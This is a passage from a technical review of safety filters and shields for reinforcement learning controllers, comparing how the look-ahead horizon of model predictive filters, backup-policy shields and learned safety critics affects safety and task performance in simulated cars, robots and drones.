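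With Wabersich and Zeilinger's settings, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the limits are 38% stricter at step 20. At around step 58 the margin would use up all the available room, so a longer horizon has a drawback here too. They prove that for any $\epsilon$, the filter keeps the system safe with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough. The theorem does not specify how small, and they chose the settings by simulation. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) also uses a terminal set with a learned model. It puts confidence intervals around the predicted path to guarantee safety with high probability.

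### How a short horizon becomes restrictive

Without a terminal condition, a short horizon made the toy car's filter too permissive. With one, a short horizon makes the filter too strict. The table shows which actions it allows at speed 3 with 9 free cells, for two possible terminal sets:

| Horizon | Plan must end at speed 0 | Plan must end at speed 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $H=1$ | none | none |
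| $H=2$ | none | brake |
| $H=3$ | brake | brake, hold |
| $H=4$ | brake, hold | brake, hold |

If the car holds its speed now, it needs three more steps to stop. The filter therefore rejects holding when $H=3$ and the plan must end at standstill, even though the car would use only 6 of its 9 cells. The horizon limits a car that starts from rest under this filter to a speed of $H-1$, so with $H=2$ it would never have reached speed 3.

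The car whose brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second would face a similar limit. With ten decisions per second and a horizon of 10 steps, it could hold its speed for one step and brake for nine, so it could stop within the horizon only from about 7 metres per second or less. If the delivery robot's plans had to end at a charger, the same horizon would keep it within one second's travel of a charger.

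A larger terminal set loosens the restriction. The toy car can always brake from speed 1 to 0 without moving any further, so the set can include speed 1, which shortens the required look-ahead by one step. If the set included every state from which the car can avoid a crash, one step would be enough, but a designer who already knew all those states would hardly need the look-ahead.

The designer can start with a small terminal set, because the look-ahead enlarges the region from which the filter can find a safe plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a way to build such a set around a point where the system can rest. They approximate the system by a linear model near that point, then calculate a linear controller and an ellipsoid within which it works. They check the ellipsoid against the full model and shrink it if necessary. In one of their examples, a linear system with two state variables,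 the terminal set covers about a seventh of the permitted states, but with a horizon of 20 steps the filter can find a safe plan from almost all of them.

### Simulating a backup policy

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, replaces the search for a plan with the simulation of one backup policy. At each step, the shield does the following:

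1. Simulate the agent's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the backup policy reaches the terminal set without passing through an unsafe state, execute the proposal. Otherwise execute the backup policy's action.

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup policy passes this test when started there. From a recoverable state, the backup policy's next action always leads to another recoverable state. The system therefore stays safe if it starts in the terminal set and the simulation is exact. Bastani assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the sensors locate obstacles correctly. For systems with randomness, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) uses repeated random simulations to give a probabilistic guarantee of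 recovery.

Computation grows only in proportion to $N$, because the shield simulates just one path. A shield could simulate the delivery robot's drive to a charger even if the drive took 36,000 steps, whereas no search could cover every sequence of that length. The predictor would still have to be accurate over the whole drive.

Bastani builds the backup policy from two controllers. In a walking robot, one stops the robot and the other keeps it standing. Reinforcement learning can train the stopping controller, which need not be reliable, because the shield tests it in simulation before depending on it. If it works badly, the shield rejects more of the agent's actions, but the robot remains safe. The second controller needs more care. For example, a pole balanced upright falls at the slightest push, so Bastani uses feedback to keep it upright and calculates the region in which this provably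 works.

The shield counts a state as safe only if its backup policy would avoid danger from there. If a car could steer around an obstacle but its backup policy only brakes, the shield treats a collision as unavoidable once the car is too close to stop.

### Planning a better recovery

A backup policy can also stall the task. Suppose an agent is driving a car toward a goal behind an obstacle, and its backup policy is to brake. The car stops in front of the obstacle, and when the agent proposes to drive on, the shield makes it brake again. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the stall to a backup policy designed only to reach the nearest safe resting point.

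Their shield uses the same test to decide when to intervene, but then looks for a more useful action than the backup policy's. A planner searches for the sequence that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

using only states from which the backup policy could still recover. The shield executes the first action of this sequence. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy acts.

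Here $n$ is the planner's horizon, not the number of steps $N$ in the backup simulation. The agent's action value $Q$ stands in for the reward beyond the planner's horizon. Safety beyond that horizon depends on the backup policy, so an error in $Q$ can make the agent take a detour but not hit an obstacle.

Banerjee and colleagues measure the cost of an intervention as recovery regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return after the shield's action if the agent acts perfectly from then on. They prove that in any state this is at most

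$$2B\gamma^n + \epsilon_m,$$

where $B$ is the largest error in $Q$ among the states reachable in $n$ steps, and $\epsilon_m$ is the planner's own shortfall, which vanishes with unlimited sampling. They describe this as an exponential decrease with the horizon, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $\gamma^n$ takes 69 steps to halve. Planning 9 steps ahead instead of 5 reduces it by only 4%, so a more accurate $Q$ would usually help more. The proof also treats the best route as one the planner may choose. If that route passes through states from which the backup policy cannot recover, the planner may not take it, and the bound doesn't cover the loss.

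They compared the two shields in 13 simulated tasks, with a planning horizon of 5. In the five tasks without moving objects, neither shield had to intervene once training was over. The other eight combined four tasks with two kinds of vehicle. One vehicle can accelerate in any direction, while the other steers with two separately driven wheels. The vehicle had to get past moving obstacles, or through openings in one or two rotating walls around the goal. The table gives averages over five training runs:

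| Task | Vehicle | Interventions per episode, standard | Interventions per episode, dynamic | Return, standard | Return, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One wall | any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two walls | any direction | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick walls | any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
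| One wall | two wheels | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two walls | two wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick walls | two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Across these eight tasks, the dynamic shield intervened about 21 times per episode and the standard one 90 times, a reduction of 76%. (Banerjee and colleagues give averages of 24.7 and 124.1 in their text, which don't match their table.) With the thick walls, the standard shield pushed the vehicle back out when it tried to enter the first opening. In most runs, the vehicle that could move in any direction still could not get past that opening at the end of training. The agent also trained on the planner's choices, so better recovery actions may not account for the whole difference.

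Three algorithms that discourage violations without blocking them had negative returns in all eight tasks. They had learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

Banerjee and colleagues also varied the planning horizon in the task with two thick walls and the any-direction vehicle. An agent with a horizon of 1 did much worse than one with a horizon of 5. An agent with a horizon of 9 performed well earlier in training than the one with a horizon of 5, but the two ended up equally good. These runs show how the horizon affects reward and the number of interventions. They don't show how far ahead a filter must look to keep the agent safe, because safety depended on the backup simulation in every run.

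Planning took 0.4 seconds per step at a horizon of 5 with unoptimised code, and the computation grew roughly exponentially with the horizon. The shield also needs a perfect, deterministic model.

### A safety critic at the end of the plan

A learned safety critic could do for safety what $Q$ does here for reward. The filter would simulate $H$ steps and then require a low estimate of the chance of later harm:

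$$C(\hat{s}_H) \le \eta.$$

Goodall and Belardinelli's learned estimate works in a similar way and extended their check from 15 steps to 30. With a critic, the designer needs neither a terminal set nor a backup policy, but the critic has to be accurate in the states where plans end. Its errors matter more when the search tries many plans, as the predictor's do. Its estimate also depends on which policy is assumed to act after the plan ends.

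The proof of recursive feasibility also fails. A low estimate in one state does not guarantee that some action leads to another state with a low estimate, so the filter may have no valid way to extend its plan.

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) reviews several learned critics. SQRL trains its critic before the agent starts on its actual task, and Conservative Safety Critic deliberately overestimates the danger. According to the paper, all the reviewed critics need some source of correct safety labels and still allow violations while the agent explores.

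### Checking for a way back

Pflueger and Everett's filter, SAVMPC, does not need a description of the unsafe states. It assumes that a system can never leave an unsafe state, so any new state from which the system can return to a known safe state must also be safe.

The filter simulates the agent's proposed action, and a planner samples action sequences to find a way back to the previous state. If the planner finds one, the filter executes the proposed action. Otherwise the agent proposes another, and after a set number of failures the filter ends the episode. Every accepted state has a route back to the one before it, so the system could in principle retrace its path to the start.

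A sampling planner rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the filter accepts any return within a distance $\delta$. This weakens the argument, because a state close to a safe one may be unsafe. To measure the effect, Pflueger and Everett simulated 300,000 random trajectories of 10 steps among 15 obstacles and compared the filter's classifications with the correct ones. In these tests, the filter wrongly rejected safe states 264,064 times with $\delta=0.075$ and 27,974 times with $\delta=0.15$, but never accepted an unsafe state.

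They then trained agents in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving around a sinkhole. They compared SAVMPC with a shield that knows the true unsafe states and with two earlier methods that learn about reversibility during training. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Pole: episodes with a violation | Pole: final reward | Sinkhole: episodes with a violation | Sinkhole: final reward |
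|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 77.3% | 542 | 4.6% | 959 |
| Learned reversibility estimate | 35.1% | 539 | 4.0% | 968 |
| Learned reset policy | 58.5% | 120 | 6.1% | 376 |
| Shield with true unsafe states | 0% | 538 | 0% | 782 |
| SAVMPC | 0% | 534 | 0% | 843 |

SAVMPC did as well as the shield that knew the unsafe states, but it used an exact simulator, and the agent could usually undo a move in the test tasks. The toy car cannot reverse, so SAVMPC would never let it leave its parking space. The filter would also miss harmful states that the system can get out of. For example, it would not count speeding as unsafe, because the car can slow down again.

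*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines a learned estimate of reversibility with a rollback that returns the environment to an earlier state. In two test environments, this combination reduced catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99% compared with ordinary Q-learning. The rollback was critical, and using the estimate without it did harm. Rollback is easy in a simulator, but a real robot cannot undo a fall down the stairs.

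### When the filter rejects every action

A filter with a terminal set may still fail to find a new plan. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter, the terminal controller must keep the system safe but may let it leave the terminal set. For example, a pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outwards briefly leaves the set. The last step of the proof then fails, because the appended action may lead out of the set.

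The rest of the old plan is still valid, however, so the filter looks for a plan one step shorter. If it still cannot find a full-length plan at the next step, it shortens the horizon again, and so on until the system reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. Unlike in RAMPS, a shorter horizon cannot make the filter miss a crash, because the plan must still end in the terminal set.

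A shield with a backup policy can switch to that policy, because it has kept the agent in states from which the policy works. SAVMPC instead ends the episode, which is practical in training but not for a car on the road.

All these responses can fail if a gust of wind or a modelling error pushes the system into a state from which no plan satisfies the rules. *Predictive control barrier functions* deals with this case by relaxing the limits at a cost. The filter first calculates the smallest violation that any plan can achieve:

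$$h(s) = \min\ \left(\alpha\,\xi_H + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lVert \xi_i\rVert\right).$$

Here $\xi_i$ is how far the plan exceeds the limits at step $i$, $\xi_H$ is how far it misses the terminal set, and $\alpha$ is a large weight. The filter then relaxes the limits by these amounts and chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal. If some plan satisfies all the constraints, every $\xi$ is zero and the filter works as usual.

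If the filter only relaxes the limits, the system may stay outside them, because reusing the old plan one step later can leave the total violation as large as before. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the limits slightly stricter at each later step of the plan. When the filter reuses the plan, each planned state moves to an earlier step with a looser limit, so the violation shrinks. They prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, $h$ keeps falling towards zero as long as the system does not start too far outside the limits and nothing disturbs it. This makes $h$ a control barrier function that is zero at the safe states.

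In a test of the method, a simulated car travelling at about 5 metres per second had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line. The filter looked 2.5 seconds ahead. The car started at the edge of the region that the proof covers and returned to the safe states every time. However, the proof does not bound how long the return takes, and the car is outside its limits until then.

Temporarily violating the constraint is acceptable for a lane marking, which a car can cross and come back from, but not for a wall. At speed 4 with 5 free cells, the toy car will crash whatever the filter does. Minimising the violation would still make it brake as hard as it can, so it would hit the wall at speed 1 instead of 4.

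## How the horizon changes task performance as well as safety

A filter that never let the toy car leave its parking space would prevent every crash, but nobody would have any use for the car. The length of the look-ahead affects how well the agent does its task in three ways:

- A planner that maximises reward over $H$ steps ignores whatever comes later, so with a short horizon it may turn down a detour that would have paid off.
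- Margins for prediction error grow with the horizon, so with a long horizon the filter may reject good actions.
- Longer plans take longer to compute, so the filter may end up acting on a plan that it made for an earlier state.

Short-sightedness is therefore a reason to lengthen the horizon, while error margins and computing time are reasons to shorten it.

A short plan can leave out nearly all the reward the agent is working towards. If an agent earns the same reward at every step, the first $H$ steps contribute a fraction $1-\gamma^H$ of its discounted total. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 5% for 5 steps, 10% for 10 steps and 39% for 50 steps. Jun and Joa blamed this weakness for the failures of their parallel filter. A filter that stays close to the agent's proposal relies on the agent to account for later rewards instead.

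### Error margins on the toy car

The toy car is again travelling at speed 3 with 9 free cells ahead. Suppose it may travel up to half a cell further than predicted on every step. The filter allows for this by adding half a cell to the distance for each step it predicts. It still uses the one-path test, so it accepts an action if the shortest distance that can follow, plus this margin, is at most 9 cells.

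| Horizon | Margin | Accelerate to 4 | Hold 3 | Brake to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H=1$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| $H=2$ | 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| $H=3$ | 1.5 | 10.5, rejected | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| $H=6$ | 3 | 13, rejected | 9 | 6 |
| $H=7$ | 3.5 | 13.5, rejected | 9.5, rejected | 6.5 |
| $H=12$ | 6 | 16, rejected | 12, rejected | 9 |
| $H=13$ | 6.5 | 16.5, rejected | 12.5, rejected | 9.5, rejected |

With a horizon of 1 or 2, the filter lets the car accelerate, which is fatal. From $H=7$, it no longer lets the car hold its speed, although the car would need only 6 cells to stop if it did. From $H=13$, it rejects even braking, so no acceptable action is left. From $H=19$, it would reject even a parked car staying still. Only horizons from 3 to 6 block the fatal acceleration and still let the car hold its speed.

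The width of this range depends on the predictor's accuracy. With an error of a quarter of a cell per step, every horizon from 3 to 12 works. With an error of one cell per step, only $H=3$ works, and with an error of two and a half cells per step, no horizon is both long enough and short enough.

Part of the problem is that the filter adds up its errors crudely. By step 13 of the plan, the car has long been stationary, but the margin keeps growing as if the car were still slipping. A filter that stopped predicting once the car had stopped would add at most 1.5 cells for holding the speed, since that plan has only three moving steps. The total would stay at 7.5 cells however long the horizon was. The filter can stop predicting early if the plan is required to end in a terminal set, because the designer has already established that the car is safe there.

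Feedback also slows the growth of the margin. Suppose the car measures its position after every step and corrects half of any deviation. The margin is then 0.5 cells after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it never reaches 1. The filter would still reject accelerating from $H=3$ onward (9.875 cells at $H=3$), but it would accept holding the speed at every horizon. The plan would have to reserve some braking capacity for those corrections.

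Neither remedy helps with things the agent does not control. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step on a grid. It could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. Their test grids have 36 or 49 cells, so to guarantee safety three steps ahead, a filter would have to treat more than half of the grid as occupied.

### Why an inaccurate model favours a shorter plan

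A longer plan can earn less reward even if the filter adds no margins. When the model is exact, planning over a shorter horizon saves time but gives worse plans. But Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when the model is learned from data, the policy that looks best over a shorter horizon can do better in reality than the one that looks best over the true horizon.

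Lowering the discount factor used for planning shortens the horizon by giving later rewards less weight without cutting them off. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$ to 10.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. A planner that considers only the immediate reward doesn't use the predicted next state, so errors in that prediction cannot affect its decision. As the horizon grows, small differences between predicted states can change the decision, and more and more policies could be rated best, some only because of accidents in the data. The horizon in effect controls the complexity of the set of candidate policies, much as the number of free parameters controls the complexity of the curves that can be fitted to noisy points.

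A simple worst-case calculation, cruder than theirs, shows the trade-off. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true effective horizon is 100 steps, and the predicted probability of any outcome at each step is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Let $h$ be the effective horizon used for planning. Giving too little weight to later rewards costs at most $100-h$. The model's errors cost at most $2\varepsilon(h^2-h)$. This grows with the square of $h$ because there are about $h$ steps at which the model can be wrong, and each error can misjudge up to $h$ steps' worth of reward. The factor of 2 appears because the planner may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. The total loss is therefore at most

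$$100 - h + 2\varepsilon\,(h^2-h).$$

| Planning horizon $h$ | Loss at most, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Loss at most, $\varepsilon = 0.0025$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92 | 90 |
| 25 | 87 | 78 |
| 50 | 99 | 62 |
| 100 | 198 | 50 |

These limits are very loose, since the whole return cannot exceed 100. But the lowest limit is at about 25 steps with the less accurate model and at the full 100 steps with the more accurate one.

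Simulations in *POMRL* (2022) agree with this. The best effective horizon became longer as the learner received more samples and when it put more weight on a correct prior estimate of the model. With an accurate model, how much performance a short horizon loses depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify several properties that limit this loss, some of which depend only on the rewards and others only on how the states change.

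*HaM-World* (2026) trained a neural network model for 100,000 steps, then froze it and changed only the planner's horizon. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as at the original horizon. The return was still above its original level on a pole-balancing task, but it was 8.8% to 85.8% lower on the other three. Prediction errors may not be the only reason for these drops, because the planner sampled the same number of action sequences at every horizon, even though longer sequences gave it a much larger space to search.

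All of this concerns average reward, and a poor model is not a good reason to shorten a safety check. The number of steps between a crash becoming unavoidable and the crash itself does not depend on the model's accuracy, so the filter still has to look $H^*+1$ steps ahead. But a designer can use different horizons for reward and safety. For example, the shield by Banerjee and colleagues plans for reward over 5 steps and simulates the backup policy for longer.

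### A value function at the end of the plan

The planner in Banerjee and colleagues' shield adds the agent's $Q$ to the end of its plan to account for later rewards. A value function $V(s)$, which estimates the total reward from state $s$ onward, can do the same. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a filter for a four-legged robot.

The robot's policy takes a list of desired footholds and works out how to move the joints. A separate planner proposes footholds for an ordinary trot, without regard to obstacles. The filter simulates the next five footsteps, which takes about 150 steps of a physics simulator, and passes the proposal on if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise it samples 512 alternative sequences of footholds, improves them over three rounds, and uses the first foothold of the result. It looks for the sequence that maximises

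$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{i}\Big(r(s_i,a_i) - d_i - M c_i\Big) + \gamma^{H}\,V(s_H).$$

Here $d_i$ is a penalty for feet that come too close to an obstacle, $c_i$ is 1 if any part of the robot touches one, and $M$ is a large number. The safety rules are therefore penalties, although the filter also moves sampled footholds out of the obstacles before simulating them.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H=5$, the last term has a weight of 0.95, so it can easily outweigh the rewards from the five simulated steps. Suppose a foothold to the left of a box gives slightly more reward over the next five steps but leads into a dead end. The planner goes left without $V$, but if it uses an accurate $V$, the low value of the dead end outweighs the small gain.

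Shirwatkar and colleagues learned the value function from the planner's own data. During simulated runs, they saved the best 30% of the sampled sequences. They then trained a small network to predict, for each saved state, the reward over the next $H$ steps plus the network's own estimate for the state reached after those steps. The network learns about rewards far beyond any single plan, but only in the kinds of situation the planner had already encountered.

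With all three search methods, switching on the value function reduced the tracking cost, which measures how far the robot departs from the proposed footholds. It made little difference to collisions. Most of the remaining collisions happened while a leg was swinging between two footholds or when the policy took an extra step, and choosing better footholds does not prevent these.

The horizon still matters when the planner uses such an estimate. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, the one-step planner did much worse than the five-step one, although both used $Q$.

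### Two quadrupeds with different horizons

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps on a simulated four-legged robot that makes 50 decisions per second. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. However, the horizon in this paper is the time window used to label a safety critic's training data, not the length of a simulated plan.

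They recorded the robot walking and labelled each state as safe if the robot did not fall within the next $H$ steps. Five networks learned to predict this label from the state and the action, and the filter combines their estimates, giving more weight to the pessimistic ones. The filter limits how much the resulting safety score may drop at each step. With their settings, the amount by which the score exceeds 0.5 may at most halve in one step, so a score of 0.9 must not fall below 0.7. If the proposed action would break this rule, the filter shifts it in the direction that raises the score fastest, using a short formula rather than a search. The filter allows a larger breach where the five networks disagree, whereas UPSi does not plan there.

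Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and tested it on both flat and uneven ground. In some tests they added random errors to its actions, and in others they gave it random shoves twice as strong as usual. With $H=1$, the robot fell more often when the disturbances became frequent. With $H=50$, the filter was often too cautious, which reduced the reward and sometimes caused more falls. With $H=25$, the success rate was usually the highest or close to it.

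Longer windows make the labels less informative. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of a shove that knocks the robot over, however well it is walking. A perfectly steady robot then has a 1% chance of being labeled "unsafe" with a window of 1 step, 22% with 25 steps and 39% with 50. The critic therefore learns that steady walking is dangerous. Ju and colleagues reduce this effect by giving distant falls less weight in training, so that a fall 25 steps away counts for about 28% as much as an immediate one, and a fall 50 steps away about 8%.

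The study reports results for the four horizons only as curves averaged over five runs. Its list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, which is not one of the four, so it is unclear which horizon the main experiments used. The study shows how far ahead a network can usefully learn to warn of a fall. A filter that simulates each step would have different errors, and its best horizon could be quite different.

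Shirwatkar and colleagues did vary the length of a simulated plan. They tried 4, 6 and 8 footsteps in a simulated room full of obstacles, with these results for their preferred search method:

| Footsteps ahead | Tracking cost | Plans that broke a rule | Time steps in contact with an obstacle | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.009 | 6.5 | 31.0 | 230 ms |
| 6 | 0.008 | 7.6 | 29.5 | 321 ms |
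| 8 | 0.006 | 7.9 | 40.2 | 797 ms |

With a look-ahead of 8 footsteps, the robot stayed closest to the proposed route but hit obstacles more often, even though the plans themselves were hardly less safe. Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to outdated plans. The filter takes 797 milliseconds to compute a plan, during which the robot keeps walking and the policy makes about 40 decisions. By the time the plan is ready, the robot is no longer where the plan assumed it would be.

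Another of their comparisons supports this explanation. They kept the horizon at 5 footsteps but doubled the number of search rounds from three to six. The computing time rose from 259 to 639 milliseconds, so the plans arrived later. Collisions also increased, with the time steps in contact rising from 28.6 to 45.8.

The exact figures may be unreliable. For one of the other search methods, the collision count and standard deviation at 8 footsteps are identical to those from a different experiment with only 32 samples. Several other counts also appear twice, which suggests copying errors. The longer computing times are easier to believe than small differences in collisions.

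On a real robot, planning 6 footsteps ahead took about 200 milliseconds, and planning 8 took about 400. With the longer horizon, the filter intervened less aggressively, and every run on the real robot succeeded. How much a long horizon slows planning therefore depends partly on the computer. A faster computer would let a filter that samples a fixed number of sequences look further ahead, but it would add few steps to the Atari shield's exhaustive search.

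### A grid where two moves are enough

In Jin and colleagues' gridworld experiments, the horizon affects only task performance, because a separate safety check keeps the agent from hitting obstacles at any horizon.

The table gives averages over six starting cells in each of the two grids described earlier. A route length of 1 is the shortest possible, and a prediction horizon of 0 covers only the immediate move.

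| Shield | Blocked route: length | Blocked route: seconds per step | Gate: length | Gate: seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops before an unsafe move | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Prediction horizon 0 | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Prediction horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Prediction horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

Extending the look-ahead by one move allows an agent that never arrived to reach its destination by a route 6% longer than necessary. Adding a second move shortens the route by less than 2% and takes about 50% more time per step in the blocked grid.

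The agent's action values come from a grid without the new obstacles, so following them still leads it along the old route. With a prediction horizon of 0, the shield corrects the values for the current cell, makes one move and discards the correction. In the next cell, the agent uses the old values again and can go straight back, which is how it ends up in a loop. With a longer horizon, the shield corrects the values over a larger area, so the agent can find a way round the obstacles before it returns to using the old values.

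Jin and colleagues also let the agent occasionally choose at random. These random choices eventually get it out of loops that its horizon is too short to prevent, but they also add some unnecessary moves, which Jin and colleagues say is why the routes stay slightly longer than the optimum.

If the horizon reached every cell, the model were complete and nothing in the grid moved, enough simulated practice before the first move would give the agent the best possible values for acting with the shield. The experiment shows that much less can be enough, but one extra move of look-ahead solves the problem here only because the grids are tiny. A long corridor with a dead end would require a longer horizon or an agent with better values.

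### Counting future corrections

A filter that makes the smallest possible change to the current action can make a sharper correction necessary a few steps later. Suppose a drone's controller keeps steering towards a boundary. The filter doesn't intervene until the last moment, then pushes the drone back sharply. The controller steers towards the boundary again, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call this oscillation chattering.

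Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, reduce it by making the filter consider its future corrections as well. They separate two horizons. Safety depends on the constraint horizon $H$, over which the plan must obey all limits and reach the terminal set. The filtering horizon $M$ is the number of corrections that the filter tries to keep small:

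$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^{\,j}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{s}_j) - a_j \rVert^2.$$

With $M=1$, this is the usual filter. With a larger $M$, the filter may make a somewhat larger correction now if it avoids a much larger one later. Later corrections get less weight because the agent's proposals are harder to predict further ahead. The filter predicts them by simulating the agent's policy, which is possible for a neural network but not for a human pilot.

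Changing $M$ does not affect the safety guarantee, because the limits on the plan stay the same. It may still affect safety in practice, because engineers measure the model's error during ordinary flight, and that estimate may be too low when the commands change direction many times a second.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small drone back and forth along a line. Its target route was 1.5 metres to either side, but it had to stay within 0.75 metres. The filter's constraint horizon was 10 steps at 25 steps per second. They repeated each flight five times:

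| Filtering horizon | Rate of change of the commands | Largest correction | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M=1$ | 30.3 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| $M=2$ | 23.2 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| $M=5$ | 13.7 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| $M=10$ | 6.2 | 0.30 m | 194 |

With $M=10$, the commands changed 80% less than with $M=1$, and the oscillation near the boundary shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. Without a filter, the commands' rate of change was 2.6, but the drone exceeded its limits.

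The number of corrections more than doubled because the filter started to slow the drone earlier, but their overall size fell by 31%. The filter that intervenes least often shakes the drone most, so the number of interventions is a poor basis for choosing between these filters.

In simulation, filtering horizons of 2, 5 and 10 took 7%, 22% and 60% longer to compute than a horizon of 1. Lengthening the filtering horizon adds much less computation time than extending the whole plan, because the number of planned actions stays the same.

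### Choosing the horizon during operation

A car on an empty road does not need the same look-ahead at every moment. In *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021), Bøhn, Gros and colleagues trained a second agent whose only action was to pick the controller's horizon at each step, between 1 and 50. They scored it on

$$\text{task cost} + \lambda_C\,(t_{\max}-t)\times[\text{violation}] + \lambda_N\,H.$$

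The middle term applies only if the controller breaks a limit, which ends the episode. The earlier this happens, the larger the term is. The last term penalizes computing time.

One of the two tests used a simulated vehicle that had to follow a path around obstacles, with information about the obstacles becoming less certain with distance. With a crash weight of $\lambda_C = 2$ and a horizon-length weight of $\lambda_N = 0.001$, a crash at step 50 of 150 incurred a penalty of 200. Cutting the horizon from 50 to 10 reduced the penalty by only 6 over an episode, so the agent had little reason to risk a crash for faster computation.

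The 10-step horizon worked best of the fixed horizons in this test. With 5 steps, the vehicle tended to stop in front of large obstacles because every route around them looked worse than waiting. Adding a value function at the end of the plan partly solved this and generally helped the shortest horizons most. With longer horizons, the controller could find better routes, but these depended more on uncertain obstacle positions. The learned horizon did about 8% better than the best alternative because it could use long plans in some situations and short ones in others.

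In the other test, a pendulum on a moving cart, the improvement was about 4%. Task performance was about the same with every horizon long enough to keep the system within its limits, so most of that gain came from less computation. Training took about 15,000 steps in each test, or 10 to 25 minutes of data. Bøhn and colleagues tested the result on only 10 episodes per task and leave open whether the method can guarantee stability.

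Another way to choose the horizon is to look ahead only as far as the model is reliable. The agent in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) learns how much error builds up along predictions from each state. It plans further ahead from states where this error stays small and relies on its learned values elsewhere. It learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free agents it was compared with.

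Both methods create a risk for safety filters that ordinary planners do not face. The predictor is often least accurate in unfamiliar states, where an unexpected accident may also be close. A filter that shortened its safety check in those states would accept more actions just when its predictions were least accurate, unless it had another safeguard. RAMPS has the same weakness when it looks for a shorter horizon at which a plan is acceptable. A designer could avoid this by varying the horizon for reward while keeping the safety check at full length.

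### Studies that varied the horizon

The horizons in these studies measure different things, so the best values are not directly comparable. None of the studies both varied how far a safety filter looks ahead with a learned step-by-step predictor and measured the effect on safety. That experiment would most directly test the argument for a short look-ahead.

| Study | What the horizon measures | Range tried | Effect on safety | Effect on the task |
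|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | Time window for a safety critic's labels | 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps | Best overall at 25; more falls at 1 and sometimes at 50 | Lower reward at 50 |
| Shirwatkar and colleagues | Footsteps in a simulated plan | 4, 6 and 8 | Most collisions at 8, probably because plans arrived late | Closest to the proposed footholds at 8 with the preferred search method |
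| Jin and colleagues | Moves simulated to choose a safe action | 0, 1 and 2 | None, since a separate check guarantees safety | Stuck at 0 in one grid; slightly shorter routes at 2 than at 1 |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Future corrections that the filter keeps small | 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps | Guarantee unchanged | Smoother flight and smaller but more frequent corrections at 10 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Steps in a recovery plan | 1, 5 and 9 | None, since safety depends on the backup simulation | Much better at 5 than at 1; 9 no better than 5 in the end |
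| Jun and Joa | Steps in a safe parking route | 10 and 20 | No collisions at either | With open routes, the single-route filter went from 0 to 50 successes out of 50 |
| Bøhn and colleagues | Steps in a controller's plan | Fixed and learned, up to 50 | Horizons that were too short broke the pendulum's limits | Best fixed horizon 10 for the vehicle; learned horizon about 8% better |
| *HaM-World* | Steps planned with a learned model | Up to 20 | Not measured | Best between 6 and 14; large losses on some tasks at 20 |

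## Training an agent with the filter switched on

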